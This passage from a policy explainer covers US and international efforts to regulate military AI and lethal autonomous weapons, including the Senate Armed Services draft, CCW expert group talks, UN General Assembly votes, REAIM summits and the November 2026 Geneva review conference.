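On 10 June 2026 the Armed Services Committee finished a draft bill for fiscal 2027 that goes much further. Liang (2026) explains in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that most of the draft's language on autonomous weapons comes from a bill that two Democrats, Coons and Jack Reed, had introduced two days earlier. The Republican majority accepted that language. Coons was also on the Foreign Relations Committee when Fick and Jenkins testified, but his written questions to Fick were about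 digital trade.

The draft largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but it is more specific than the Declaration on almost every point they share.

| Subject | Declaration | Armed Services draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Trained personnel and a responsible chain of command | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" and supervision by human operators |
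| Switching off | One example of a safeguard | Methods to intervene or terminate, with fail-safes for manual control |
| Records | Documentation that defense personnel can audit | Records of the data and logic behind target selection |
| Testing | "Appropriate and rigorous" | Realistic conditions and adaptive adversaries, checked by the Pentagon's operational test office |
| Failures | Safeguards to detect and respond to them | A central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses |
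| Nuclear weapons | No provision | No use of AI for a decision to launch or detonate |

The Pentagon's budget request would weaken the testing rule by cutting the operational test office by two thirds. The draft leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons.

Liang attributes the Senate's sudden interest to unease about the Trump administration. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered companies selling AI to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use" of it. The Pentagon then took coercive measures against Anthropic, which had refused to remove contract terms that barred using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. These disputes were about what American forces may do, which the Armed Services Committee can settle by law. The Foreign Relations Committee oversees the diplomats who ask other countries to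 behave similarly.

In the summer of 2026, the Senate rules still had to pass the full Congress to become law, and Liang considered their prospects uncertain. The House Armed Services Committee approved a less extensive version on 5 June, which directs the Pentagon to update its own policy and leaves it more discretion.

### If a treaty on autonomous weapons reached the Senate

The Committee would matter much more if the UN talks on autonomous weapons produced a binding agreement. The main forum for those talks is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of weapons through separate protocols. If governments agreed on a protocol for autonomous weapons, a president who wanted to join it would submit it to the Senate, which would refer it to the Committee. The Committee would normally hold a hearing and then vote on a resolution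 of advice and consent, to which it can attach reservations limiting what the United States accepts. The full Senate would then vote.

Earlier CCW protocols took years to win Senate approval. The United States signed the convention in 1982, and the Senate approved it in 1995 with two protocols, one on fragments that X-rays cannot detect and one on mines. President Clinton submitted protocols on incendiary weapons and blinding lasers in January 1997, but the Senate did not consent to them until September 2008. It attached a reservation to the incendiary weapons protocol that lets American forces use these weapons against military targets in populated areas if they judge that the alternatives would cause more harm to civilians.

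Some agreements wait in the Senate without a vote. The United States had already signed protocols to treaties on nuclear-weapon-free zones and submitted them to the Senate when Jenkins, in her 2024 testimony, urged senators to act on them. A protocol banning weapons that the Pentagon can now approve would probably meet strong resistance, and 34 senators could block it if all 100 voted.

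## How does the Declaration relate to the UN talks on autonomous weapons?

The Declaration and the UN talks are separate efforts that both cover autonomous weapons. The Declaration gives guidance on every military use of AI, but the main UN talks deal only with lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Most governments in those talks want a treaty that would ban some of these weapons and restrict others.

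### Four places to discuss military AI

| Forum | Subject | Who takes part | How it decides | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | All military AI | Governments that choose to endorse it | Each government decides for itself | None |
| CCW | LAWS | 128 parties, including the major military powers | Consensus | A protocol would bind the states that join it |
| UN General Assembly | LAWS and, in separate resolutions, military AI | All 193 UN members | Majority vote | Resolutions are recommendations |
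| REAIM summits | All military AI | Invited governments, companies, researchers and campaigners | Each government decides whether to endorse the closing document | None |

Software that recommends targets to an officer falls outside the LAWS talks because a person still makes the final choice, even if the officer approves every recommendation by reflex. If the army connects the software to a drone that attacks on its own, the drone falls within the talks, and a treaty could forbid it. The Declaration covers both systems but does not forbid either.

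The CCW decides by consensus, so a single party can block a decision. No state has a veto in the General Assembly. The Assembly cannot make the CCW act, but it can start its own treaty negotiations, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no country with nuclear weapons has joined.

Diplomats have discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. The talks began as informal meetings, and in 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to continue them, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Despite the name, its members are state representatives. In 2023 the parties told the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This meant drafting the parts of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be binding.

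The GGE's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, did this through a "rolling text" that he revised over the sessions. The December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) characterizes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as the chair later told a United Nations meeting. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the agreed text as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

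### The case for a treaty

The most prominent supporters of a treaty are the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions. In *Preserving human control over the use of force*, the ICRC's president recalled that the two jointly appealed in October 2023 for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Spoljaric, 2025). The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict, and those designed to attack people. For all others, it wants limits on matters such as the type of target and where and for how long the weapon operates.

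The ICRC's main objection to autonomous weapons applies however well they work. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, said in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is a moral problem and "not something that you can fix with better technology". The Declaration has least to offer treaty supporters on this point. Its measures on testing, training and bias would make a weapon more reliable, but none would rule out a reliable drone that picks out people and kills them.

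Hinds also argued that commanders must answer for violations of the law because machines cannot. The United States agrees that commanders are responsible. The disagreement is over how much a commander must know and control when the weapon, rather than a soldier, chooses the target.

Stop Killer Robots, the campaign group that attacked the Declaration's first draft, also worries that voluntary rules will take the place of law. There is little sign that the Declaration has drawn supporters away from the treaty. The number of states that support negotiating on the basis of the rolling text grew from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, a monitoring project linked to the campaign.

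The worry is more convincing when applied to governments that never wanted a treaty, because voluntary guidelines give them something constructive to propose instead. But the United States was already doing this before the Declaration existed. In December 2021 it rejected a binding instrument in the CCW and suggested a non-binding code of conduct.

### The American reply

The United States has long held that existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. That law forbids attacking civilians and using weapons that cannot be directed at a military target. An autonomous weapon that strikes at random is therefore illegal even without a new treaty.

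The United States and several allies first proposed the Draft Articles on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in 2023. The articles list prohibitions and precautions that the sponsors derive from existing law. In *Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2025), a speech to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the American delegate welcomed Czechia as the eleventh state to endorse them.

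Treaty supporters can point to blinding lasers as a precedent. In 1995 the CCW's parties adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, even though general rules against unnecessary suffering already existed, and the United States later joined it. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a blinding laser is a particular device with few other uses, while autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, including missile defenses that have to react faster than a person can. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore need much more careful drafting. The ICRC's approach of banning some autonomous weapons and restricting others is partly an answer to this problem.

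American officials also argued, as they did at the first plenary, that governments should not wait for the UN. The Declaration went from a first draft to 46 endorsing states in nine months, while governments in the CCW have talked for more than twelve years without agreeing on a protocol. But it is easier to get states to endorse a declaration than to change what their armies do. The United States has also helped slow the CCW down, which weakens any argument based on the CCW's slowness.

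A treaty would bind only the states that joined, and the countries most advanced in these weapons might stay out, as the nuclear powers stayed out of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Inspectors would also struggle to verify compliance, since a software update could turn a drone that waits for an operator's approval into one that doesn't. But a treaty would make it illegal for its parties to use a prohibited weapon, whereas the Declaration lets each state judge what is appropriate.

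### Endorsing states on both sides

Austria is the clearest example of a state that has endorsed the Declaration and also wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. Before the CCW's review conference in November 2026, it joined Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing treaty negotiations. New Zealand has also endorsed the Declaration, but Brazil, which led the push for negotiations, has not.

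Other endorsing states resisted binding rules at the conference. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Politico report in which two EU diplomats named the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel as resisting such rules. All except Israel have endorsed the Declaration. France, another endorsing state, wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, while Germany supported an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol.

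Austria's position is consistent, because a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) would not cover most of what the Declaration covers. For example, an army could obey a ban on certain weapons and still buy badly tested intelligence software.

### How the United States voted at the UN

Draft resolutions on disarmament go first to the General Assembly's First Committee, where every UN member has a seat, and then to the full Assembly. The table lists the First Committee votes in the order for, against and abstaining.

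| Year | LAWS | US vote | Military AI | US vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | For | No resolution | None |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | For | 165–2–6 | For |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | Probably against | 166–5–5 | Against |
| 2026 | 163 for | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

The 2026 figure comes from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Totals in the full Assembly can differ from those in committee because some delegations miss one of the votes. The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, passed in the full Assembly by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions.

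These majorities are much larger than the number of states that want a treaty. The LAWS resolutions have mostly kept discussion going. The 2023 text asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views, and the 2024 text arranged consultations in New York the following May. The 2025 text only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges", and Stop Killer Robots said it was extremely disappointing that the text did not reflect the majority's wish to start negotiations. A government could vote for these resolutions and still oppose a treaty, as the United States did in 2023 and 2024. Russia voted against them in both years, and the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) called the resolutions' goal unacceptable.

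The military AI resolutions have a broader subject, closer to the Declaration's. The 2025 resolution urged states to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI and provided for a three-day meeting in 2026 to exchange views. Five states voted against it: the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

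### What it did at the REAIM summits

At the first REAIM summit, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States joined the call to action and launched the Declaration. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, it endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" along with about 60 other governments.

The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The United States attended, but neither it nor China endorsed the closing document, "Pathways to Action". Only 35 of the 85 governments present signed it, including Britain, France, Germany and South Korea, which are America's partners in the Declaration.

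### Did the American position change?

The Biden and Trump administrations both opposed a binding treaty and preferred the CCW to the General Assembly. In October 2025 the American delegate still called the CCW's GGE "the best forum for multilateral work on LAWS". The two administrations differed in their willingness to support non-binding texts written with other countries.

The United States explained its opposition to the military AI resolution in its 2025 *Explanation of vote*. It said the administration would reject all UN efforts "to assert control over AI", arguing that letting the UN decide how AI develops would hold back innovation and be "a gross violation of national sovereignty". It also presented itself as the "gold standard" for military AI, noting that the Pentagon was the first to issue a policy on autonomous weapons and to adopt ethical principles for AI.

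The resolution itself gave the UN no control over anyone's AI. The United States implicitly recognized this when it warned that the text "risks starting down" a path towards a global regime, so its objection was to what the discussions might become. That concern could also explain why it accepts the GGE, where it can block any result, but not a process in the Assembly, where it can't.

In the statement, the United States also said it welcomed engagement on military AI outside the UN. That description fits the Declaration, which the statement did not name, and also REAIM, whose document the United States declined to endorse three months later. An objection to UN control cannot explain that decision, because the REAIM summits are independent of the UN and their documents are not binding.

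The United States also voted against a 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, which the First Committee approved by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. Among other things, the resolution called on nuclear-armed states to ensure that humans keep ultimate control over the use of nuclear weapons. The first draft of the Declaration had asked states to do much the same, and the United States still has a similar policy. It probably objected more to a UN process on its nuclear forces than to the principle of human control.

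### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 for their seventh review conference, which had to decide what would follow the GGE's expiring mandate. Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations and repeated his appeal in a video message. The seven-country group that included Austria and Brazil wanted a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarizes Guardian reporting.

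Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published a count titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The Swiss broadcaster swissinfo similarly estimated, as quoted in Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, that nearly 100 countries had spoken in favor of binding negotiations. This support would very likely have been enough in a forum that decided by majority.

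Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. It also blocked formal negotiations and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued informally. NPR reported that the United States then proposed five years of discussions on non-binding guidelines. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command the month before.

Under a compromise announced early on Saturday morning, the GGE has two years to "elaborate" an instrument on LAWS and will report back in 2028. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, confirmed the main terms in a statement reported in Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026). The ministry said the consensus rule had prevented agreement on a mandate for a binding instrument, which a majority of states had requested, and that the parties would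 settle the instrument's legal form at the end of the negotiations.

The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one. The GGE previously had to formulate elements of an instrument and now has to write the instrument itself. But both mandates leave open whether the result will be binding. The United States did not get the five years or the explicit commitment to voluntary rules that it wanted. It can still insist on voluntary rules in 2028, because the GGE has to work by consensus.

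Reactions split along the same lines as the debate. The Swiss ministry called the outcome a significant step forward. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might view it less favorably. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and the ICRC regretted the decision and renewed its appeal for a treaty.

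Supporters of a treaty could take the subject to the General Assembly or negotiate among themselves, as governments did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 after the CCW failed to agree on bans. The United States has joined neither of those treaties. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria stayed with the CCW this time and softened their demands in the final hours. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they feared leaving with nothing.
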